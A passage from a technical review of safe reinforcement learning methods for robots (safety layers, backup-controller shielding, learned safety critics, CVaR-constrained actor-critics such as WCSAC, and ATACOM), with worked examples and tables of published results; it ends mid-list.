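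Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, studied this problem with three simulated agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. Their "hard" layer enforces every constraint, so it cannot correct the actions when that is impossible. Their "soft" layer can violate constraints but is penalized for doing so, which means it always has a solution. If the penalty is high enough, that solution is the same as the hard layer's whenever the hard layer has one. When the agents started in safe positions and faced no disturbances, there were no collisions with either layer. With random disturbances, 57% of episodes involved a situation that the hard layer could not solve. Over 8,000 training episodes, the agents collided about 195,000 times without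 a layer, 112,000 times with the hard layer and 3,900 times with the soft one. Like the hard layer, CALOS cannot correct an action when it finds no solution. If none of the 26 combinations works, the quadrotor carries out the policy's own action, clipped to what the motors can deliver.

### Dangers more than one step away

A one-step prediction often detects a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a layer checks the actions of the earlier car, which drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, every 0.1 seconds. In one step the car travels 1 m, and full braking shortens this by only 2.5 cm. Even with a perfect one-step prediction, the layer therefore does not change the policy's action until the car is about 1 m from the wall, although the car needs 10 m to stop. At 0.9 m, the layer would need a deceleration of 20 m/s², four times what the brakes can provide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action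 Projection* (2025) counts an action as safe only if the next state is feasible under some policy, which checking k(s′) alone does not test.

Another limit of Dalal and colleagues' formula is that it predicts no change in k when a is zero. That is right for the ball, whose action sets its velocity, but a spaceship keeps drifting with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues compensated by adding a margin, so the layer began correcting actions when the ship was 0.05 from a wall, in a corridor of width 1. A margin is enough if the robot can always stop within it. They acknowledged that, in general, an action can have long-term effects that put their goal out of reach.

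Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, tested the safety layer on a wider range of robots. They added it to TRPO and trained the layer's model on data from the first third of training, when the layer was off. The table gives the mean cost and reward per episode at the end of training for robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards.

| Robot | Cost, TRPO | Cost, with safety layer | Reward, TRPO | Reward, with safety layer |
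|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.68 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 23.86 | 0.48 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Point mass | 7.46 | 3.52 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Two-legged walker | 9.81 | 12.74 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 7.97 | 45.98 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

The layer worked well on the drone and the arm, though it reduced their reward considerably. On the ant, it led to almost six times the safety cost of using no safety method. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which fits poorly when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. If g points in the wrong direction, each correction can push the robot towards the hazard. The results come from only two seeds, but the ant did about as badly when the hazards moved.

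### Shielding with a backup controller

Looking further ahead requires an assumption about what the robot will do after the next step. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, assume that a backup controller can take over, and they permit an action if that controller could then still bring the system to safety.

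Before training, the designer has to supply this controller and an invariant set, a region inside the safe set that the system never leaves while the backup is in control, whatever the disturbances. The designer must also know a bound on the disturbances and the size of the sensor noise, and each episode has to start in the invariant set. The rest of the dynamics can be unknown, and the agent learns them with Gaussian processes, a form of regression that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. The uncertainty is small near past data and grows with distance from them.

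At each time step, the shield works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The Gaussian-process model predicts the next N states, on the assumption that the system takes this action first and then follows the backup controller.
3. For each predicted state, the shield computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability, such as 99.99%.
4. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the backup controller.

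In the navigation tasks that Goodall and Belardinelli use, the backup policy brakes. The shield therefore checks whether the agent could still stop before the obstacle after taking the proposed action. This is the same condition as for the braking car, but a learned model replaces the stopping-distance formula v²/(2b).

The safety proof relies on the shield permitting an action only after checking a route back to safety. If the shield rejects the next proposed action, the backup controller can still follow the route approved by the previous check. Each check may be wrong with probability ε, so by the union bound the probability of any violation in T steps is at most Tε. With ε = 0.0001, the probability of no violation is at least 98% for an episode of 200 steps and 90% for one of 1,000 steps.

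The policy learns from short simulated episodes inside the Gaussian-process model, where violations do no harm. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the mean return, or total reward, at the end of training, with the share of safe episodes in brackets. DMPS, an earlier shielding method, needs an exact model of the dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit expected cost and use neither a model nor a backup controller.

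| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a cart at a target speed without letting its pole fall | 30.7 (1.00) | 65.1 (1.00) | 152.0 (0.98) | 171.0 (0.81) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3 (1.00) | 81.2 (1.00) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.88) |
| Reach a goal past one obstacle | 22.9 (1.00) | 20.2 (1.00) | 15.3 (0.94) | 34.2 (0.00) |
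| Reach a goal past two obstacles | 15.5 (1.00) | 11.3 (1.00) | 8.6 (0.92) | 33.4 (0.00) |
| Hop on one leg without falling | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,000 (1.00) | 1,005 (0.98) | 624 (0.00) |

The shield had no violations on any of the ten tasks by the end of training, and it often matched or beat DMPS despite having to learn the dynamics. The policy was still unsafe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

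On the hopping robot, the method depended entirely on the backup controller, because the invariant set was so small that the shield rejected the policy's action at every step. The return of 1,000 is therefore the backup controller's reward for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli built that controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. They checked the invariant set with 256 random simulations per candidate size, which is strong evidence but not a proof. For the cart and the hill, they calculated both the controller and the invariant set from the known equations of motion. Someone with an unknown system would first have to find both in another way.

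### When the Gaussian-process model is wrong

The shield's guarantee holds only once the model is well calibrated, meaning that the true next state lies within the model's uncertainty bounds. Early in training, the model was not yet well calibrated, and the agent violated constraints until it had collected enough data.

The proof also assumes that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution at every step of the recovery. This is an approximation, because nonlinear dynamics generally skew a Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the assumption statistically on 5,000 trajectories sampled from the model for each task. Predictions for the cart task mostly passed, but on the obstacle tasks every prediction from the twelfth step to the twentieth failed. The two researchers regard the assumption as broadly satisfied because the departures from a Gaussian were small. However, even a small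 skew can matter here, because the guarantee concerns outcomes with a probability of one in 10,000. The test also could not reveal errors in the model, since the samples came from the model itself.

The size of the ellipsoids is also a problem. Their default radius of 3.82 standard deviations comes from a one-dimensional formula. The formula is correct for a single flat boundary, but in the four dimensions of the cart task, an ellipsoid of this radius contains about 99.4% of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.99%. The clean results suggest that the shield had a larger safety margin than these tasks required, but they do not confirm the stated probabilities.

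Sampling would avoid the Gaussian assumption. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows many random trajectories through an ensemble of neural networks, so its predictions can be skewed or have several peaks. Goodall and Belardinelli decided against sampling because it requires too much computation. Each check would need about 46,000 trajectories to establish a violation probability of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence. In their timing test on the cart task with a 100-step horizon, 5,000 trajectories took 116 seconds and the Gaussian calculation took 6.5 seconds.

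### A critic that predicts falls

A backup controller with a large invariant set is hard to find for a walking robot. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a learned critic instead of a backup controller or an invariant set. They train the critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall, and they use its prediction to correct the policy's actions.

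The training data come from the robot's own episodes. A time step gets the label 1 if no failure follows within H steps and 0 if one does. A failure n steps ahead has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, or 0.28 at 25 steps, because the present state is less certain to have caused a more distant failure. As the policy improves, failures become rare, so the algorithm stores them separately and draws 80% of each training batch from them. The critic's output is therefore better read as a safety score than as a probability.

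A second part of the training loss makes the score behave like a control barrier function (CBF), a function whose permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. With Ju and colleagues' settings, the score may lose at most half of its margin above 0.5 in one step, so a score of 0.9 may drop to 0.7, but a score of 0.5 must not drop. A third part keeps the score from changing abruptly between similar states.

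During an episode, each step runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action a₀.
2. Five critics, trained from different starting weights, score it. The filter uses the average of the two lowest scores, a CVaR over the critics' disagreement and not over the possible outcomes of the action.
3. If the score is lower than the barrier condition allows, the filter computes the shortfall d and the gradient v, the direction in which a change of action raises the score fastest.
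4. The robot carries out the corrected action a* = a₀ + v · d / (vᵀv + σ²/1000), where σ is the standard deviation of the five scores.

This is Dalal and colleagues' projection with an added σ term, and with a plus sign because a higher score is safer. The σ term weakens the correction when the critics disagree. If d = 0.2, σ = 0.3 and v has length 1, the term makes almost no difference. If v has length 0.01, so that the action hardly affects the score, the term cuts the correction from 20 to about 10.5. This limits very large corrections, but the corrected action may then not satisfy the barrier condition.

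After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the critics and then the policy, using PPO. The policy's loss includes the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions, so the policy learns to propose actions that need less correction.

Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes or noisy actions. Their method succeeded more often than both plain PPO, which failed quickly under noisy actions, and PPO with a learned CBF filter that looked only one step ahead. They tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. A one-step horizon missed slow failures, while a 50-step horizon made the critic harder to train and often too cautious.

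They also compared the critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots. On flat ground, the critic warned of a failure 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with 17% for SafeFall, but its false alarm rate was higher, at 7% compared with 2%. On uneven ground, which was not part of its training, the critic missed 18% of unsafe episodes.

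The method has no formal guarantee, so a wrong critic can let the robot fall or correct a harmless action. Ju and colleagues observed the second error in a variant whose critic scores only states and uses the simulator's standard dynamics to predict the next one. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted state's score dropped to about 0.5 while the actual next state's score stayed close to 1, so the filter intervened unnecessarily. The main version avoids this error by scoring the state and action together, without a dynamics model. It handled pushes better than the variant but did worse with very frequent action noise.

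The critic needs no backup controller, but its training data must include failures. A simulated robot can fall as often as training requires. Ju and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot. They suggest fine-tuning the critic with real data to correct for differences between the simulator and the real robot.

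## Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic: limiting the tail of accumulated cost

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) changes the policy instead of correcting individual actions. Like SAC-Lag, it needs neither a dynamics model nor a backup controller, but it limits the CVaR of future cost (the average over the worst share of outcomes) rather than the expected future cost.

WCSAC uses a distributional critic, a network that estimates the whole distribution of future cost, because CVaR cannot be computed from the mean alone. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. The original from 2021 fits a Gaussian distribution, and the later one learns quantiles.

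### Learning a mean and a variance

Let Z be the discounted cost from state s on. After one step, Z = c + γZ′, where c is the cost of that step and Z′ is the discounted cost from the next state s′. Taking the mean of both sides gives the usual recursion for a critic:

m(s) = c + γE[m(s′)].

For the variance, square both sides first. The mean of Z² is c² + 2γcE[Z′] + γ²E[Z′²], and the mean of any squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. Subtracting m(s)² then gives

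σ²(s) = c² + 2γcE[m(s′)] + γ²E[σ²(s′) + m(s′)²] − m(s)².

Yang and colleagues took this recursion from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019). WCSAC's critic also has the action as an input, which the formulas here leave out. Inserting the formula for m(s) shortens the recursion to

σ²(s) = γ²(E[σ²(s′)] + Var[m(s′)]).

The future cost is thus uncertain because chance determines the next state, and because chance also affects everything after it.

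Suppose a robot crosses a wet floor. With probability 0.1 it slides into an area where it incurs a cost of 50, and otherwise it incurs none. Without discounting, m is 5 and σ² is 0.1 × 50² − 5² = 225, so σ is 15.

Two networks learn m and σ². For each stored transition, the right-hand sides of the recursions provide targets, and training minimises

(m − m_target)² + (σ − σ_target)².

This is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

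Minimising the loss can underestimate the standard deviation if each target comes from a single sampled next state, as is usual in critic training. The minimising σ is the average of the target standard deviations, which is at most the square root of the average variance. On the wet floor, nine targets in ten have a variance of 0 − 5² = −25, which an implementation has to raise to zero. The tenth has a variance of 50² − 5² = 2,475, so its standard deviation is about 50. The average of the ten standard deviations is about 5, a third of the true value of 15.

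### Reading CVaR from a Gaussian

If the future cost is Gaussian, its CVaR has a closed form:

CVaR = m + σφ(Φ⁻¹(α))/(1 − α).

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability α. The table shows the factor multiplying σ and the largest factor possible for any distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which is √(α/(1 − α)).

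| Level α | Factor on σ for a Gaussian | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 3.00 |

The wet floor example reaches the largest factor at level 0.9. The worst tenth of outcomes are exactly the slides, so the true CVaR is 50, while the Gaussian formula gives about 31. With a budget of 40, the critic would accept a policy that it should reject. At level 0.5, the formula overestimates the CVaR, giving 17 when the true value is 10. A Gaussian fits well when the total is a sum of many small, independent costs. It is most dangerous at high levels, when the disasters lie in a long tail or a second peak.

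### Learning quantiles instead

The later version of WCSAC uses an implicit quantile network, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Its inputs are the state, the action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and its output Z_τ estimates the cost that the future stays at or below with probability τ. For each transition, training draws two random values, τ and τ′, and computes the error

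δ = c + γZ_τ′(s′) − Z_τ(s).

If δ is positive, the estimate was too low, and the loss weights the error by τ. If δ is negative, the weight is 1 − τ. For τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The expected loss is therefore minimized when a tenth of the targets lie above the estimate, which is the definition of the 0.9 quantile. In practice, the loss is quadratic for small errors, which makes training easier but can bias the estimated distribution.

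WCSAC estimates the CVaR by averaging the network's outputs for random values of τ between α and 1. On the wet floor, a well-trained network would output 50 for every τ above 0.9, so the average for α = 0.9 would equal the true CVaR.

High levels are still harder to estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that the error in CVaR at level α is at most e/√(1 − α), where e is the root mean square error of the quantiles. If e is 2, the CVaR can be wrong by up to 2.8 at level 0.5, 6.3 at level 0.9 and 20 at level 0.99. A designer could lower the budget by this amount to be safe, but e is unknown because nobody knows the true distribution.

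### The multiplier and the budget

The constraint enters through a Lagrange multiplier, as in SAC-Lag, but the estimated CVaR replaces the expected cost in the updates of both the actor and λ. The actor learns to maximise

Q_r(s, a) − λ · CVaR(s, a)

plus the entropy bonus, where Q_r is the reward critic's estimate. At level 0, CVaR is the mean, and the Gaussian version becomes SAC-Lag.

The critic discounts future costs, so the budget must be discounted too. Yang and colleagues do this by assuming that an episode's cost is spread evenly over its steps. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is then 0.025 per step, which gives a discounted budget of 2.5 when γ = 0.99.

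They call a policy safe if the CVaR of the future cost is within the budget at every step that the policy visits. This sounds like a stepwise constraint, but the quantity it limits is a sum. Suppose a robot violates a requirement at every hundredth step, without exception, at a cost of 1 each time. At the moment of a violation, its discounted future cost is

1 + 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99²⁰⁰ + … ≈ 1.58,

and at all other steps it is lower. Nothing is random, so the CVaR is the same at every level. The robot stays within the budget of 2.5 at every step and still commits ten violations in 1,000 steps. Earlier violations do not reduce what it may do later, because the sum contains only future costs. A budget of zero would rule out single violations, but a budget of zero on the mean already does that.

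WCSAC also enforces its CVaR limit only on average across states, because it updates λ with the mean CVaR over states from the replay buffer. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) identifies this as a likely reason why the quantile version exceeded its cost limits in tests on Safety Gymnasium. For example, if one starting state in 100 always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always lead to none, the mean of the states' CVaRs is 1. But the CVaR at level 0.9 over all episodes is 10, because one in ten of the worst 10% of episodes costs 100 and the rest cost nothing.

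Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, also average over starting states. They consider this more cautious because the average of the CVaRs is at least as large as the CVaR of the average cost. That is true for a portfolio, where gains and losses offset each other, but an episode has only one starting state, so a robot that starts in a bad one bears the full cost.

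### Plans that the agent later abandons

A CVaR limit set at the start of an episode can conflict with decisions made later. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with rewards, which works the same way with costs. From state A, an agent moves to state B with probability 0.1, and otherwise its cost is 0. In B, it can accept a cost of 2 or take a gamble that costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

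At level 0.9, the worst tenth of outcomes from A are exactly those that pass through B. The gamble costs 1.3 on average, less than the certain cost of 2, so the best plan from A is to gamble. Once the agent is in B, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes all cost 4. If the agent applies level 0.9 again there, it prefers the certain 2 and abandons the plan.

One remedy is to commit to the risk assessment made at the start. The risk level then has to change along the way, so the agent uses 0.9 in A but 0 in B, where the plan depended on the mean. The policy must therefore depend on what has happened so far. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* adds the discounted cost so far to the state, and its algorithm provably converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions.

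Nested risk measures avoid the conflict in another way. A static CVaR is a single number computed from the distribution of the total cost. A nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the episode and applies CVaR at every step:

ρ(s) = CVaR_α[c + γρ(s′)].

In B, the certain cost has a value of 2 and the gamble a value of 4, so the agent plans to accept the certain cost and later does so. This match between plan and later choice is called time consistency. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) defines it as the requirement that if one outcome is at least as good as another at the next step, whatever happens until then, it must also be at least as good now.

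The nested CVaR is consistent, but its caution builds up with every step. Gagne and Dayan add a remote danger to their example, which in terms of costs is a cost of 7 that occurs only after four unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 0.1. At level 0.9, the nested CVaR treats each unlucky step as if it were certain, so the agent prefers a cost of 6 at the start to a one-in-10,000 chance of a cost of 7.

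Nested CVaR is also hard to interpret, because it depends on when the agent learns of bad luck as well as on the total cost. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with the same distribution of total reward but different nested CVaRs. A limit of 25 on nested CVaR therefore gives little information about the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. According to a theorem cited in *Beyond CVaR* (2025), entropic risk, log E[exp(βZ)]/β, is the only convex risk measure that depends solely on the distribution of Z and has the recursive property needed for consistency.

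WCSAC applies the same risk level in every state, so its policy can abandon plans. Gagne and Dayan simulated the three approaches in a small grid at level 0.82. The agent could exit on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2, and random slips moved it down towards a lava pit, which carried a loss of 15. The agent that committed to a plan at the start headed for the reward from every position. With a fixed level, the agent set off towards the reward but turned back after a slip. With a nested CVaR, it gave up on the reward immediately.

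### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues first tested the critics on a toy game in which a spy goes on 100 missions and the agent chooses how much risk to take on each. The total cost was nearly Gaussian, and both critics kept its CVaR at level 0.9 within the budget. In a second variant, spies who had gathered too little information after five missions retired early, so the distribution of total cost had two peaks. The Gaussian critic then satisfied the constraint only at levels up to about 0.3, while the quantile critic satisfied it at every level tested.

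They then compared the algorithms on Safety Gym, with ten seeds and a budget of 25. In the first task, a point robot drives to goals among hazards. In the second, a car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes with the final policies.

| Algorithm | Goal: reward | Goal: mean cost | Goal: CVaR at 0.5 | Button: reward | Button: mean cost | Button: CVaR at 0.5 |
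|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| SAC-Lag | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian, level 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| WCSAC, quantiles, level 0 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| WCSAC, quantiles, level 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

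Only the quantile version at level 0.5 kept the CVaR within the budget on both tasks, and it earned almost no reward on the button task. Much of the improvement came from the type of critic rather than the tail constraint. At level 0, the quantile version limits the mean cost, as SAC-Lag does, but its mean cost on the goal task was 23.4, compared with 40.4 for SAC-Lag.

With the Gaussian critic, λ soon settled at a low value even though the real costs were far above the budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the critic wrongly estimated the policy to be safe, so training stopped reducing the cost. They also acknowledge that WCSAC does not keep the agent safe during training and that they have not proved that it converges. WCSAC is still a common baseline, for example in *BCPPO* (2026).

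### Using real episodes to set the multiplier

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), by Keswani and colleagues, addresses critics that underestimate the tail. It records the total costs of recent episodes and raises λ if their CVaR is above the budget. The actor still uses a quantile critic to judge which actions are risky, but an error in that critic no longer directly lowers the penalty. SL-SAC also uses several reward critics and adds noise to their updates, which keeps the critics different from one another and makes their average more reliable.

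Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC and the quantile version of WCSAC on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds, a cost budget of 25 and a risk level of 0.5 for both methods. In six of the tasks, a simulated body must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The other four involve navigation.

| Task | WCSAC: reward | WCSAC: mean cost | SL-SAC: reward | SL-SAC: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
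| Ant, speed limit | 2,846 | 10.6 | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,705 | 29.1 | 3,004 | 5.1 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 2,995 | 7.2 | 5,184 | 0.0 |
| Car, reach goals | 10.3 | 6.8 | 22.2 | 10.1 |
| Point, reach goals | 5.5 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 16.9 |

SL-SAC's mean cost was within the budget on all ten tasks and was the lowest of six algorithms on seven of them, including a tie with WCSAC at zero. Its reward was higher than WCSAC's on nine of the ten. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a much stricter budget of 0.1 collisions or similar events per episode, its cost was lower than the other methods' but still exceeded the limit.

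These are mean costs, although SL-SAC is meant to control the tail. They still limit how large CVaR can be. For non-negative costs, it is at most the mean divided by 1 − α, or ten times the mean at α = 0.9. A mean of 2.5 or less therefore guarantees a CVaR within the budget of 25. SL-SAC's averages meet this condition on three tasks, all with speed limits. On the other seven, CVaR could be within the budget or far above it.

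### When the tail is controllable

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (October 2026). They trained standard algorithms for a million steps, ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs, which gives the CVaR at level 0.9. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most the budget of 25. The table shows results for four of the five algorithms they tested on the point robot's goal task.

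| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

CPO would pass an ordinary evaluation because its mean cost is below the budget of 25, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes is more than five times the budget. On two harder navigation tasks, the tail costs are 10 to 18 times the budget.

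Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the goal task: a critic that predicts whether any violation lies ahead, the remaining budget as part of the state, a multiplier driven by the CVaR of recent episodes, and a quantile critic that penalises the predicted tail of each action's cost. The last two resemble the main parts of SL-SAC. All four failed in the same way, with the reward falling towards zero as the penalty grew while the CVaR stayed above about 130. A robot that starts outside the hazards and never moves would have no cost, so these policies lost the reward and were still less safe than a robot that stays still.

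Several methods succeeded on the tasks with speed limits, including OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work. OQ-SAC combines quantile critics with a search for promising actions during data collection, and uses a fixed multiplier for each task. Tetteh and Fleming also tested a Gaussian WCSAC at level 0.9.

| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: CVaR at 0.9 | WCSAC: reward | WCSAC: CVaR at 0.9 |
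|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker | 1,617 | 10.7 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,016 | 179.8 |

These results did not require a constraint on the tail. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR in OQ-SAC with the mean, the policies for the half-cheetah and the hopper remained tail-safe in all three runs. SAC-Lag also produced tail-safe policies on both tasks when its training budget was 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they tried this with only one seed. This fits the bound above, because a low enough mean also limits the tail.

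Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A half-cheetah can consistently run just below the speed limit, and all 200 of OQ-SAC's test episodes on that task stayed within the budget. On a navigation task with buttons, some episodes were both safe and high-reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. Tetteh and Fleming present this as a pattern in their data, not a proven cause, because all their successes were on speed-limit tasks and all their failures were on navigation.

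They also varied the number of hazards on the goal task, using one seed per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, the robot earned no reward, and the CVaR was 116 even though 94% of episodes were within the budget. The six episodes over the budget must have had an average cost of at least 177. A high share of safe episodes therefore doesn't rule out very high costs in the others.

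*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that share, and its results on the same goal task are more encouraging. The method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution the designer considers acceptable. The reference includes separate probabilities for a cost of exactly zero and for reaching the limit, since many episodes fall at one of these two points. If the observed costs are close enough to the reference, the next update increases reward. Otherwise, it only reduces cost. Over the last fifth of ten million training steps, 98.7% of episodes were within the budget, compared with 25.8% for CPO. The average reward of the safe episodes was 9.8, about half of CPO's 19.2. SteinGate treats all costs above the budget as equal, so these figures don't show how far the remaining 1.3% exceeded it.

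Keswani and colleagues' results also suggest that smaller tails are possible on this task. WCSAC's mean cost in their experiments was 3.2, which implies a CVaR of at most 32 at level 0.9, although its reward was only 5.5. In Tetteh and Fleming's runs with the standard number of hazards, the CVaR was 110 or more. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the training rather than the task. Implementation also matters a great deal. On the ant task, WCSAC earned 2,846 with Keswani and colleagues' quantile critic and adaptive multiplier, but −683 with Tetteh and Fleming's Gaussian critic and fixed multiplier.

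## ATACOM: choosing actions along the constraint manifold

WCSAC learns what is dangerous from the costs an agent incurs, so it cannot prevent violations early in training. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) instead uses a constraint function k and a model of how the robot moves, both supplied by the designer before training. A fixed formula converts each of the policy's actions into a command that respects the constraint, so the agent only has to learn the task. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2021), by Liu, Tateo and colleagues, introduced the method. The version described here, with its safety theorems, comes from *Safe reinforcement learning on the constraint manifold* (2025), by Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues.

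The formula converts the policy's action into a command for the robot, and the learning algorithm treats this conversion as part of the environment. The replay buffer stores the policy's action, not the converted command, so the algorithm needs no changes. In the 2021 experiments, Liu and colleagues combined ATACOM with five standard algorithms, including PPO, DDPG and SAC. The policy can start random, and the designer does not have to provide a backup controller.

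### From an inequality to a surface

ATACOM first turns the inequality k(s) ≤ 0 into an equation by adding a slack variable μ ≥ 0:

k(s) + μ = 0.

The slack is the remaining safety margin. If k is minus the distance to a wall, a robot 2 m from the wall has a slack of 2, and a robot touching the wall has a slack of 0. An unsafe state would have a negative slack, which the definition rules out.

The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy the equation form the constraint manifold. A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks flat up close. For example, if a robot moves on a line with position s and constraint k(s) = s ≤ 0, its constraint manifold is the half-line μ = −s in the plane with axes s and μ, ending at the origin. Every point on the manifold has a safe position, so the robot satisfies the constraint as long as it stays on the manifold.

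The tangent space at a point is the set of directions in which the state and slack can move while staying on the manifold to first order. On the half-line, s and μ must change by equal and opposite amounts. ATACOM therefore lets the policy choose only among tangent directions.

To make this work near the boundary, the controller treats μ as a coordinate with a control of its own:

μ̇ = A(μ)u_μ.

The dot denotes the rate of change over time, and u_μ is a virtual control that exists only in the calculation. The function A is zero at μ = 0 and increases with μ. If A(μ) is at most Lμ and u_μ never falls below −m, these "slack dynamics" ensure that μ(t) ≥ μ(0) · exp(−Lmt), so the margin can keep shrinking but doesn't reach zero in finite time.

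### The controller

The model of the robot has to be control-affine, which means that the controls enter linearly:

ṡ = f(s) + G(s)u_s.

The drift f is the motion that happens without any control, such as the effect of wind, and G describes how the controls u_s change the state. By the chain rule, k changes at the rate J_k(f + Gu_s), where the Jacobian J_k is the row of derivatives of k with respect to each state variable. The sum k + μ stays constant if

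J_k f + J_k G u_s + A(μ)u_μ = 0.

Let ψ = J_k f, the rate at which k would rise without control, and collect the other coefficients in the row J_u = [J_k G, A(μ)]. The condition becomes ψ + J_u(u_s, u_μ) = 0, a linear equation with more unknowns than equations. ATACOM uses the solution

(u_s, u_μ) = −J_u⁺ψ − K J_u⁺(k + μ) + B_u u.

Here u is the policy's action and K is a positive gain. The pseudo-inverse J_u⁺ gives the smallest controls that have a required effect on k + μ. The columns of B_u span the tangent space, which is the set of directions that J_u maps to zero.

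The robot on the line shows what each term does. Suppose the policy controls its velocity directly, so ṡ = u_s, and let A(μ) = μ. Then J_u = [1, μ], and the only tangent direction, scaled to length 1, is (μ, −1)/√(1 + μ²). The tangential term B_u u therefore turns an action u into the velocity

ṡ = μu/√(1 + μ²).

An action of 1 moves the robot towards the boundary at a speed of 0.89 when μ = 2, 0.10 when μ = 0.1, and 0 at the boundary. The slack μ shrinks at the same speed as the robot moves, so k + μ stays constant. Even if the policy outputs an action of 1 at every step, the robot slows down as it approaches the boundary. Starting from μ = 0.1, the remaining margin is about 0.037 after one second and 0.0007 after five.

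Now suppose a wind pushes the robot towards the boundary at a speed of 0.5. The drift compensation term −J_u⁺ψ gives u_s = −0.5/(1 + μ²), so the controller cancels 20% of the wind at μ = 2, 99% at μ = 0.1 and all of it at the boundary. Far from the boundary, the uncancelled wind still pushes the robot closer. A wind away from the boundary needs no compensation, so the implementation replaces ψ with max(ψ, 0), which Liu and colleagues call drift clipping.

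The contraction term −K J_u⁺(k + μ) corrects constraint violations. If an error puts the robot 0.05 beyond the boundary, where μ = 0, a gain of 10 moves it back at an initial speed of 0.5, and the violation shrinks by 63% every tenth of a second.

At each control step, the program does the following:

1. It measures the state and sets μ to −k(s), or to a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶ if −k(s) is smaller than that.
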